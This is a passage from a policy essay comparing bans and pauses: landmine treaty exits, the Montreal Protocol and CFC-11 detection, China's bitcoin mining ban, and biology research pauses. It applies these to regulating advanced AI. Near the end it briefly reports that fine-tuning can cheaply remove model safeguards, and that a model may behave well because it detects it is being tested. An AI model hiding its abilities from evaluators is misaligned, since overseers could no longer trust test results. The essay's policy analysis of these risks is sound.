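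A country can leave the Mine Ban Treaty on six months' notice. The three Baltic countries left on 27 December 2025, and the mine clearance charity MAG expected Finland to follow on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Finland's exit has since taken effect, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted*. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

Ukraine could not leave this way, because a country at war when its notice period expires stays bound until the war ends. In July 2025, Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty has no clause on suspension, and several other parties objected.

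The departing governments had a serious argument. A ban that binds Finland but not Russia denies Finland a cheap weapon for slowing an invasion, while the likely invader keeps it. Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025) replies that the exits seem meant more to show resolve than to add a useful defence, and notes that civilians made up 85% of recorded landmine casualties in 2023. That figure comes largely from wars and old minefields in poorer countries, so it may overstate the danger from mines that a careful army fences off and maps. It is still a fair warning that mines can go on harming civilians after a war.

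The exits also show that a completed step, such as destroying a stockpile, can still limit a country after the legal ban ends. Finland joined the treaty in 2012 and had destroyed its stock by the end of 2015, so it had few mines to lay when it regained the right to own them. Brussels Signal (2025) reported that Lithuania planned to start making mines in early 2026 in cooperation with Finland. Rebuilding a stock takes time and money, which gives other countries some warning, but it delays a determined government by perhaps a few years.

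### The Montreal Protocol: lowering a ceiling to zero

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart. This releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1987, when 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, the world was making more than 1.8 million tonnes of such chemicals a year, according to the UN's environment programme (UNEP, 2012).

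The protocol limits production and "consumption", defined as production plus imports minus exports. The original text, published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1990), began with a freeze at the 1986 level from 1 July 1989. It then lowered the ceiling to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998, but included no plan to reach zero.

The ceiling applies to the harm a country's chemicals can do, so officials multiply each chemical's tonnage by a number for how strongly it destroys ozone. The number is 1.0 for CFC-11 and 0.8 for CFC-113. A country could therefore replace 100 tonnes of CFC-11 with 125 tonnes of CFC-113. This let industry cut first wherever it was cheapest.

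The parties then tightened the timetable several times. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date for developed countries forward to 1996. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), in its updated text, lists further changes from Vienna in 1995 to Kigali in 2016. UN records in UNEP's *Annex A* give the final timetable for CFCs:

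| Step | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 1986 | Average of 1995–1997 |
| Freeze | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| Cuts | 75% from January 1994 | 50% from January 2005, 85% from January 2007 |
| End, apart from essential uses | January 1996 | January 2010 |

The treaty was fairly easy to tighten because the parties can vote to speed up the cuts for a chemical already on the list. Unusually, this "adjustment" binds every party after six months, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country must ratify. Governments could therefore begin with a modest step and strengthen it as the science improved and substitutes appeared.

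The treaty divided its deadlines by actor, giving developing countries later dates because they had done little of the damage and feared the cost of substitutes. These countries also receive money from a Multilateral Fund. The parties agreed on US$695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026).

The delay had drawbacks. Developing countries could increase their use of CFCs until 1995–1997, the period used to set their starting level. Factories in some countries could also lawfully make CFCs for 14 years after other countries had banned them, and in the 1990s smugglers brought thousands of tonnes into the United States for old car air conditioners.

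Another problem was that CFC makers might move to countries outside the treaty. Parties therefore had to ban CFC imports from non-parties within a year of the protocol taking effect. From 1993, they also could no longer subtract exports to non-parties when calculating their consumption, according to the text in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989). Those exports then used up part of a party's own allowance. For example, a country that made 100 tonnes, imported 10, and exported 30 to parties and 20 to non-parties would have a consumption of 60 tonnes under the old rule and 80 under the new one.

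By 2012, 197 countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol, which UNEP describes as the first universal ratification of any treaty. The trade rules and the fund both gave outsiders a reason to join, but nobody can say how much each contributed. The parties have since phased out about 99% of the controlled chemicals. Their task was easier than disarmament because a small number of companies made most of the CFCs, substitutes arrived within a few years, and no government thought its survival depended on CFCs.

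### How scientists found the illegal CFC-11

By 2010 the ban on producing CFCs covered every country, and countries reported making almost none. But a supply ban leaves the existing stock in place. In 2008 old products still contained about 1.42 million tonnes of CFC-11, mostly in insulating foam, which releases it slowly into the air. If about 3% escapes each year, half is still there after 23 years.

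Scientists can work out how much CFC-11 the world emits without asking anyone. The sum resembles finding how fast a tap is running from the water level in a bath and the rate at which it drains:

emissions = amount destroyed in the air + change in the amount in the air

In the decade after 2002, the air held roughly 5.8 million tonnes of CFC-11. About one part in 57.5, or roughly 100,000 tonnes, broke down each year, but the total fell by only about 50,000 tonnes a year. People must therefore have been releasing about 50,000 tonnes a year.

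Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, did this calculation properly, using air samples from remote stations. They estimated that emissions stayed at about 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012, even though they should have been falling as the stock of old foam shrank. Then the concentration of CFC-11 in the air began to fall only half as fast as before. Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions had risen to 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000.

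They had two other signs that emissions had risen. People emit most CFC-11 in the northern hemisphere, so new emissions increase the difference in concentration between northern and southern air, and this difference had grown by 50%. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, autumn air rich in CFC-11 was also rich in other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts, but only after 2012.

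The team also looked for causes of the increase other than new production. Changes in air movement high in the atmosphere could account for at most half of it. For leaks from old foam and equipment to explain it, the leak rate would have had to double within 15 years, but American emissions were falling. The most likely explanation was unreported new production.

Measurements in Hawaii are taken too far from Asia to locate the source. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which are close enough to detect individual plumes of pollution. They used weather models to trace each plume to its origin, much as Meselson's team had used the wind at Sverdlovsk. CFC-11 emissions from eastern mainland China were 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year higher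 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase, and the source of the rest remains unknown. Rigby and colleagues found no significant increase anywhere else they could measure, but large parts of the world have no suitable stations nearby.

In 2018, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, investigated Chinese foam makers and found that many were using CFC-11 illegally, as it recalls in *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*.

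Global emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to the level before the increase. Eastern China's emissions fell from about 15,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2017 to 5,000 in 2019. That drop accounts for roughly 60% of the global fall, though with a wide margin of error.

Publicity and enforcement probably caused much of this. China began inspections in late 2018 and promised stricter controls. But the inspectors found only small amounts of illegal production, far less than the measurements implied. Emissions of chemicals linked to making CFC-11 had also started to fall one to two years before emissions of CFC-11, so some producers may have stopped before the first study came out in May 2018. Scientists had been discussing the anomaly at conferences since 2016, and producers may have heard about it.

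The damage to the ozone layer was probably small because the episode was short. But most of the illegal CFC-11 went into foam, adding between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the stock that will leak out over the coming decades.

### What an independent measurement adds to a ban

Countries reported almost no CFC-11 production, so their reports would not have revealed the illegal production. The people who detected it by sampling the air needed neither those reports nor permission to enter a factory. Biological weapons inspectors, by contrast, would have needed a country's declarations and its consent to a visit.

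The measurements also showed the amount and the region, which made the finding hard to dismiss. By contrast, the Soviet government could blame the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on bad meat for 13 years because outsiders had no data of their own from the city.

CFC-11 is unusually easy to measure because it has no important natural source, lasts for about half a century, and is mixed around the whole planet by winds. Biological weapons laboratories and landmine factories give off nothing comparable. Even so, the first study of the rise in CFC-11 emissions was published about five years after they rose. Air measurements also capture only the gas that escapes. Most of the CFC-11 stayed in the foam, so illegal production may have been several times larger than the rise in emissions.

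Good evidence mainly stops a government from pretending that nothing is wrong, which matters only if the government cares about being caught. China had much to lose and little to gain from defending a few foam makers, so it acted. Assad's government thought it needed its chemical weapons to survive, and it had Russia's protection, so investigators' clear findings changed much less.

Good measurements also help countries that comply with a ban. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* that China's emissions of another banned CFC had kept falling, which they take as evidence that the phase-out succeeded. China can cite that finding without asking others to trust its own figures.

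Scientists can also find harm that breaks no rule. The Montreal Protocol exempts chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), Reimann, Western and colleagues found in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026) that about 3.6% escapes and that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. At current rates, the leak would delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years. Stricter enforcement would not prevent the delay, because the treaty allows this use.

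## Outright bans and pauses that last until rules exist

Governments took about 20 years to phase out CFC production, but sometimes they stop an activity all at once. An outright ban lasts until someone repeals it, while a pause lasts only until a specified event, such as the adoption of rules. The choice of event affects who has a reason to hurry.

### What ends a pause

| What ends the pause | If officials do nothing | Who gains from the delay |
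|---|---|---|
| A date | The activity restarts | People who want to restart it |
| A finding about the danger | The activity stays stopped | Opponents of the activity |
| A new rule | The activity stays stopped | Opponents, and rivals whom the pause does not bind |
| A new regulator | The activity stays stopped | The same people |

Suppose a company earns $10 million a month from an activity, and planned rules would cut this to $6 million. If the activity stays lawful until the rules arrive, each month of delay is worth $4 million to the company. If the government pauses the activity until then, each month of delay costs the company $6 million. The pause gives the company a good reason to help officials finish the rules, though it will still push for lenient ones.

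People who want the activity gone have the opposite incentive, since they can turn a pause into a near-permanent ban by holding up the rules. A new regulator is probably the easiest thing to hold up, because a legislature can withhold its budget or refuse to confirm its head. The American superintelligence bill would make the end of its pause on AI development depend on a new regulator.

Banning an experiment until scientists show that it is safe can prevent them from showing this, because they may need to do the experiment to find out.

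### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency that no central bank issues. "Miners" run computers that race to solve a numerical puzzle by guessing. The winner adds the next block of transactions to a shared record and earns new coins. Large miners keep thousands of specialised machines in sheds where electricity is cheap.

China first restricted financial dealings in bitcoin. In December 2013 the central bank and several ministries barred banks and payment companies from handling it. In September 2017 officials ordered the closure of the exchanges where people traded bitcoin for ordinary money. Neither step stopped bitcoin mining, because miners could sell their coins abroad. Two years after the exchanges closed, China still did over three quarters of the world's bitcoin mining, according to Citi Newsroom.

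Chinese local governments had often welcomed cryptocurrency miners, who bought surplus hydropower in Sichuan and coal power in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia. But in 2021, after missing its energy targets, Inner Mongolia announced that it would close its cryptocurrency mines by the end of April. On 21 May a committee of China's cabinet called for a crackdown on mining and trading, and other provinces followed within weeks. On 18 June, Sichuan told power companies to cut off 26 suspected mines by 20 June.

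A national notice in September banned new mines and told local governments to phase out existing ones, but most existing mines had already lost their electricity in June. The mining ban was therefore close to an outright ban, although restrictions on banks and exchanges had come years earlier. Existing mines got no exemption or compensation.

The state-owned grid companies were well placed to enforce the ban because they knew where the power went. A common mining machine of the time drew about 3.25 kilowatts, so a mine with 10,000 of them drew 32.5 megawatts, as much as a small town.

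The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a British research group, publishes an index that estimates how much mining each country does:

| Date | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46.0% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |

China's share was also zero in July 2021. Rauchs (2021) pointed out in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* that it had been falling sharply even before the crackdown. Mining was growing fast elsewhere, so the amount done in China probably changed little before 2021. The ban therefore didn't cause the whole drop from 75.5% to zero.

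Much of the mining moved to other countries. Citi Newsroom reports that mining worldwide fell by 38% after China's crackdown, then recovered by 20% in July and August. Taking the world total before the crackdown as 100, it fell to 62 and then rose to about 74. The American share more than doubled, but the total was smaller, so American mining grew from about 17 to 26 on that scale. Russia's share rose from 6.8% to 11% over the same months, according to an update by Rauchs. Together, the United States, Kazakhstan and Russia gained about 16, roughly a third of the 46 that China lost. These gains and losses are rough because they treat April as the level just before the crackdown. By early 2022 the world total had passed its old peak.

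### How the index locates miners

Researchers can estimate total mining from public data, much as they can estimate CFC emissions from the air. The bitcoin network publishes a "difficulty", which sets how many guesses a block takes on average:

guesses per second ≈ difficulty × 2³² ÷ average seconds between blocks

At a difficulty of 25 trillion and one block every 600 seconds, Bitcoin miners are making about 179 exahashes (billion billion guesses) a second. If blocks start arriving every 900 seconds at the same difficulty, a third of the mining has stopped, so Chinese miners could not hide a drop that large.

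Locating the miners is much harder. Most miners join a pool, which combines their guesses and splits the rewards. A few pools gave the Cambridge researchers summaries of where machines connected from, based on internet addresses. The researchers calculated each country's share within those pools and applied those shares to mining worldwide.

The pools covered only a little over a third of mining, and several had Chinese origins. The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* also warned about the limits of the sample. If the sample covered 37% of mining and put China's share at 46%, but China had only 30% of the rest, its true share would be about 36%.

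Miners can also disguise their internet addresses by routing traffic through another country. PC Gamer's *China's illegal bitcoin miners go off-grid* treated the index's zero reading for China as proof that the crackdown had worked, while reporting that some miners had gone underground. But in September 2021 the index showed China's share back at about 22%. That much mining would have been hard to rebuild in a month. The Cambridge researchers thought it likely that many miners had never stopped and had hidden behind foreign addresses over the summer.

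In January 2022, hidden mining made up 21% of the world total, or about 40 exahashes (40 quintillion guesses) a second. At 95 trillion guesses a second per machine, this would take some 420,000 machines and 1.4 gigawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce. Some miners used small power stations off the main grid. Others presumably had help from local officials or spread their machines over many sites.

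### The recombinant DNA pause, 1974 to 1976

American biologists had tried a gentler approach in the 1970s, when they asked one another to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. By 1973 scientists could put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Some scientists worried about putting genes from a tumour virus into a microbe that lives in the human gut.

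In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes they did not naturally have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The group asked only for caution with other animal DNA, so much of the field could carry on. The pause would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to contain them.

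The letter was not binding, and no one inspected laboratories. A scientist who ignored it risked a bad reputation and perhaps trouble getting published. Even so, there is no well-known case of a laboratory breaking the pause. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and their leaders mostly knew one another. They could also expect a short wait, because the letter called for an international meeting early the next year.

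About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its risk, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They wanted the most dangerous experiments to wait. Scientists then had interim rules until the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued formal guidelines in June 1976.

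Under the guidelines, funding replaced peer pressure as the means of enforcement. Institutions must follow them as a condition of NIH support, according to NIH (2026). Private companies without NIH money could choose whether to follow them. NIH relied heavily on institutions to police themselves, and breaches could go unnoticed for months. In 1977, for example, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results, but the public learned of the breach only later that year.

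Some work moved abroad. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert went to a British military laboratory at Porton Down to work on the human insulin gene, because the American rules required the highest level of containment for that work. The laboratory was very secure, so this move did not defeat the purpose of the rules.

Starting in the late 1970s, NIH relaxed the guidelines as the feared accidents did not happen. This may be because the pause worked well or because the experiments were never very dangerous. The scientists who largely ran the process also wanted to resume their experiments, which gave them a reason to be quick and perhaps too lenient. The guidelines have lasted much longer than the pause. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy covering all biohazards.

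### The gain-of-function pause, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily or infecting new hosts. It can help scientists design vaccines and predict how viruses will evolve, but an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic.

Flu researchers first tried a voluntary pause. In January 2012, they agreed to stop experiments on making H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

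On 17 October 2014, after safety failures at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious through the air in mammals. It also asked scientists to pause work that already had federal or private money. Private laboratories and foreign ones without American funding could lawfully refuse.

The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but NIH later let 10 of them continue, including some that aimed to develop animal models for testing MERS treatments. The government had applied the pause broadly and then had to exempt work it considered useful or safe enough.

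Finding a breach of the pause depended on what researchers wrote in their grant proposals and progress reports. NIH decided that a project by the American group EcoHealth Alliance, partly carried out in Wuhan, China, fell outside the pause. It asked the group to report at once if an altered bat coronavirus grew much faster than the original. In 2021 NIH said the group had failed to report a relevant result promptly, which the group disputed. The dispute shows how hard it is for a funder to police an experiment on another continent. NIH also said the viruses studied were too distantly related to the one behind covid-19 to have caused the pandemic.

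The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, which took over three years. In December 2017 NIH lifted the pause and added a review before funding, as *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reports. The review panel has since reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed, according to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine. Either few proposals were dangerous, or funding agencies sent the panel too few of the dangerous ones.

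### The gain-of-function pause that began in 2025

A broader policy on risky biological research was due to start on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

Trump's order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), told officials to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the United States. It also told them to end funding for such work in "countries of concern", such as China, and in other countries with inadequate oversight. The domestic suspension would last "at least until" a new policy was complete, so it could continue after that.

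NIH quickly told grant holders to review their own projects, including unfunded collaborations, according to the University of Maine. A further notice on 18 June gave institutions until 30 June to finish the review and report anything that qualified (Elliott, 2025). NIH later suspended dozens of projects.

The White House was much slower with its own work:

| Task in the order | Deadline | What happened |
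|---|---|---|
| Revise the screening rules for synthetic DNA orders | 3 August 2025 | Missed |
| Replace the policy on risky research | 2 September 2025 | Policy dated 20 July 2026, 321 days late |
| Set a strategy for research without federal money | 1 November 2025 | A working group still had the question in July 2026 |

On the first task, Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* lists a later article in *Science* about new American rules for ordering synthetic DNA, though these may not be the rules the order called for.

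Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts of the research policy for NIH, told Reason that officials had no practical excuse for missing the deadline. He and other critics of gain-of-function research wanted lasting restrictions, so the delay frustrated them even though a suspension was in force. A later official could lift the suspension without replacing it.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition. Research that only might produce a dangerous result can still get funding if an independent body reviews it first.

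The suspension continues after the policy's release until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review body. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed that flagged projects would stay paused until NIH had its own requirements. Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions had until 16 January 2027 to create their own review committees, and they must have their procedures in place before sending agencies a proposal that needs review. Even if everyone met these deadlines, some scientists could have spent 20 months under a pause that was originally tied to a 120-day task.

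Detection still starts with the researchers, who must state in writing whether their work might qualify. Each year, the review body may audit up to 25% of the statements in which researchers answered "no". If it picks them at random and catches every false statement it audits, a lie has at most a one-in-four chance of being discovered that year. At those odds, by the calculation used earlier for smugglers, lying would break even if the gain were a third of the loss. The loss can be large, because an institution that breaks the rules may lose its current funding and up to five years of federal life sciences funding.

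Privately funded research is mostly outside the ban. Institutions that take federal money must report such work, but those that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to copy the federal safeguards. According to the policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require new legislation. The policy also generally does not restrict purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless a listed foreign entity takes part.

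The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, objected that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead. The objection is fair against a permanent ban but weaker against a short pause on the riskiest experiments, because a pause only delays vaccine studies and could prevent a virus escape that nobody can reverse.

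### One step or several?

A one-step ban prevents a buying rush if it covers use as well as sale. People in China had no reason to stock up on cryptocurrency mining machines they could no longer use. American gun buyers did have a reason to stock up in 1994, because guns bought before the ban stayed legal. But banned machines may still be valuable abroad. Chinese miners shipped many of theirs overseas, so a government that wants to reduce an activity worldwide may also need to control exports.

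A ban imposed in a single step also has no later steps that could lapse. Sichuan closed its listed mines in days, whereas Canada's ban on owning certain rifles has been on hold since 2020. Pauses have a similar problem, since the promised rules may be late or weak. The government can also redefine what counts as finished, as it did in 2026.

A sudden stop is possible only if someone already controls something the activity depends on. Chinese officials controlled most of the electricity, and American agencies controlled the grants, so neither had to build an enforcement body first. Both had much less control over people who didn't depend on them, such as miners with their own power supply or laboratories with private funding.

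Stages are better when officials do not yet know which work is dangerous. A broad stop also halts harmless projects, and nearly half of the projects halted in the 2014 pause later got permission to continue. The 1974 letter called for a pause on two kinds of experiment. Scientists then set interim rules and later formal ones, which they could loosen as they learned more. Most of the work could resume after about seven months, much sooner than under either federal pause, although the scientists also faced less political conflict and mostly agreed with one another.

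A government could combine the two approaches by stopping the most dangerous work at once and publishing interim rules that take effect automatically if the permanent ones are late. Scientists would then know the longest they might have to wait, and opponents of the work could not extend the pause by stalling. The interim rules would have to be strict, or companies would gain by waiting for them instead of helping to finish the permanent ones.

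## What supply, ownership and use mean for advanced AI

Officials in Sichuan could close the province's listed bitcoin mines within days because they controlled the electricity. Governments could control AI at similar points, but mostly early in the chain from making chips to using models. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, while anyone with enough disk space can copy a finished model.

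### The chain of acts for AI

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes a key machine needed to produce them. Even an advanced country would probably need more than ten years to copy this supply chain, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues against building superintelligence.

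The chips go into data centres, the largest of which hold hundreds of thousands of them. Each chip draws about as much power as an American home, so a large data centre needs as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can spot it. Building a data centre inside a mountain would not hide its power supply. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that running 10,000 chips on diesel would take about one tanker truck of fuel a day, and 200,000 chips would take about 20.

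Ownership is concentrated too. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. A cluster of a few hundred chips is much easier to hide than a large one, because it uses no more power than an ordinary factory.

Training happens inside these buildings, and from outside it looks much like answering customers' questions. Few companies can afford to train a leading model from scratch, but many more can fine-tune one, which means adjusting an existing model with a little extra training. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards for as little as $200, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*, so anyone drafting a ban on training has to decide whether it covers fine-tuning.

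A company can sell access to its model over the internet while keeping the weights private. If something goes wrong, it can cut off a customer or withdraw the model. A company can also publish the weights, making it an "open-weight" model that anyone can download, change and run. After that, the company cannot withdraw it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

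The numbers of actors below are rough judgements.

| Act | Who can do it | How visible it is | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making advanced chips | A handful of companies | Very visible | Production can stop, but sold chips remain |
| Building a large data centre | Dozens of companies and governments | Visible to satellites and power companies | Yes, by switching it off |
| Training a leading model | Perhaps 10 to 20 companies | Hidden inside the data centre | Only by deleting every copy of the weights |
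| Publishing weights | Anyone who has them | Usually public | No |
| Selling access | A few large providers and many small ones | Visible to customers | Yes, if nobody else has the weights |
| Holding weights | Anyone with enough storage | Almost invisible | Nobody can check that an owner deleted every copy |
| Running a model | Anyone with enough chips | Visible only at large scale | The run can stop, but the harm may last |

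A government's best chance to act is before a dangerous model exists. A ban that covers only release would let companies build such models and keep them. The Centre for Future Generations points out that a model could then be stolen, or staff could release it by accident. It cites Meta's LLaMA model, whose weights spread further than the company intended.

### Weights last forever, but chips age

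In the stock model used earlier for guns, AI weights have a loss rate of almost zero, and every owner can copy them. Suppose 1,000 people download a model's weights before a ban, and everyone who has them gives a copy to one new person each year. The number of copies doubles every year and passes a million after ten years. So a supply ban that starts after the weights are published may never reduce the number of copies.

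A possession ban would also have little effect. New Zealand could not tell how many owners had kept their guns because it had no list of the guns, and similarly, nobody has a list of everyone who copied a file. Police could still prosecute anyone they caught. Respectable companies would probably delete their copies, but the people most likely to misuse the model would have the least reason to do so.

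Old weights can become less dangerous, though. A model that finds flaws in software loses some of its value to criminals as companies fix those flaws. The danger falls much less if the model gives good advice on making a poison.

Chips are closer to ordinary goods because they break and become too costly to run. If owners lost or retired 20% of them a year, half would be gone in about three years. The 20% rate is an assumption. A ban would also make old chips more valuable, which would encourage owners to keep them running, as happened with American machine guns.

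Fast growth in chip sales makes an early ban on new chips unusually effective. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. With steady growth at that rate, the past 12 months account for 60% of all the computing power ever sold. A ban a year ago would have left the world with less than half the AI computing power it has now.

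But the same chips can do more each year as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. If the stock of chips shrinks by 20% a year while efficiency triples, the remaining chips can still do 2.4 times as much as the whole stock could a year earlier (0.8 × 3). A chip ban would therefore slow progress without stopping it, unless governments also restricted research. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests making it illegal to publish some AI research. That would probably deter most scientists, but it would be hard to enforce against private work and would cover a lot of harmless research.

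Chips also limit what people can do with weights they already have. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes up about 1.56 terabytes and fits on a cheap disk, but running it is much harder. The software organisation Mozilla lists a set-up with 64 or more AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top model on a common index, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below.

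A government that controlled large groups of chips could therefore keep many owners from running the biggest published models, at least for a few years. It would also have to monitor rented computers, since a person with a copy of the weights can rent chips by the hour.

### How soon open models catch up

Open models trail closed ones by only a few months. On an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, calculated 4.4 months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best open model was 93 days behind and the best American one was 177 days behind.

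The gap seems wider for hacking, one of the more worrying abilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* describes GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

AISI tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, on 70 short hacking tasks, where it matched a closed model released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it was about seven months behind closed models. AISI gave the second result less weight because it was based on few scenarios. For most of 2025, AISI had put the gap at six to ten months.

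Some estimates are higher. A test by an American government agency put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind, although The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the agency may have a political agenda. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that the gap is almost twice what public tests show, perhaps because developers prepare their models for tests they can see. If so, a measured gap of four months would mean an actual gap of nearly eight.

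Legislators who wait for a closed model to show a dangerous ability may have three to eight months to stop an open model from matching it. Even eight months is a short time for a government. New Zealand passed its gun ban almost unanimously and still took nine months to collect the banned guns. Legislators would also need China's help, because Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models.

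### Why a compute threshold ages

A limit on training compute caps the number of operations, but as training becomes more efficient, developers can build more capable models within the same limit. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁵ operations to reach today. The table shows how many it would take later if efficiency improved 3-fold or 6-fold a year.

| Years later | 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year |
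|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

After two years, a developer could reach the same ability with between 3% and 11% of the operations that the law allows.

Published estimates of the rate vary considerably. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that for language models it halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8-fold a year. Their range of 5 to 14 months equals a gain of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, so a 6-fold rate is slightly faster than their fastest case.

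These studies measure training from scratch, so they miss cheap improvements made afterwards, such as giving a model tools or better instructions. Tom Davidson and colleagues found in 2023 that most of the techniques they surveyed helped a model as much as a 5-fold increase in training compute would. A company could use such techniques to get much of the benefit of exceeding a limit on training compute while staying under it.

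Ageing also makes a breach easier to hide. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of recent years, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. A cluster of 750 would need about 386 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. Two years later, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in 43 days at the 3-fold rate, or 11 days at the 6-fold rate.

The threshold becomes too strict in another way as chips get faster and budgets grow, because an increasing number of ordinary models exceed 10²⁵ operations. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, an essay against building AI that matches people at most tasks, warns that faster hardware would make such a limit apply to smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually to single chips.

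The essay proposes a cap of 10²⁷ operations that governments can adjust. To keep the same ability out of reach, they would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year at the 3-fold rate, and by five sixths at the 6-fold rate. A law could let a regulator lower the cap without a new vote, much as the Montreal Protocol let its members speed up cuts without ratifying a new treaty. Each cut would make the cap cover more companies and university laboratories, so it would become harder to enforce and less popular.

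A capability threshold does not become outdated in this way, and the British and American superintelligence bills both define their bans by capability. But officials can apply it only to a model that exists, and the tests can mislead them. The Centre for Future Generations warns that a model may behave well in a test because it detects that it is being tested, and that people may find new abilities only after release. The result also depends on how much effort the testers make. AISI thinks its tests may slightly understate what open models can do, because it did not tune the models for the tasks.

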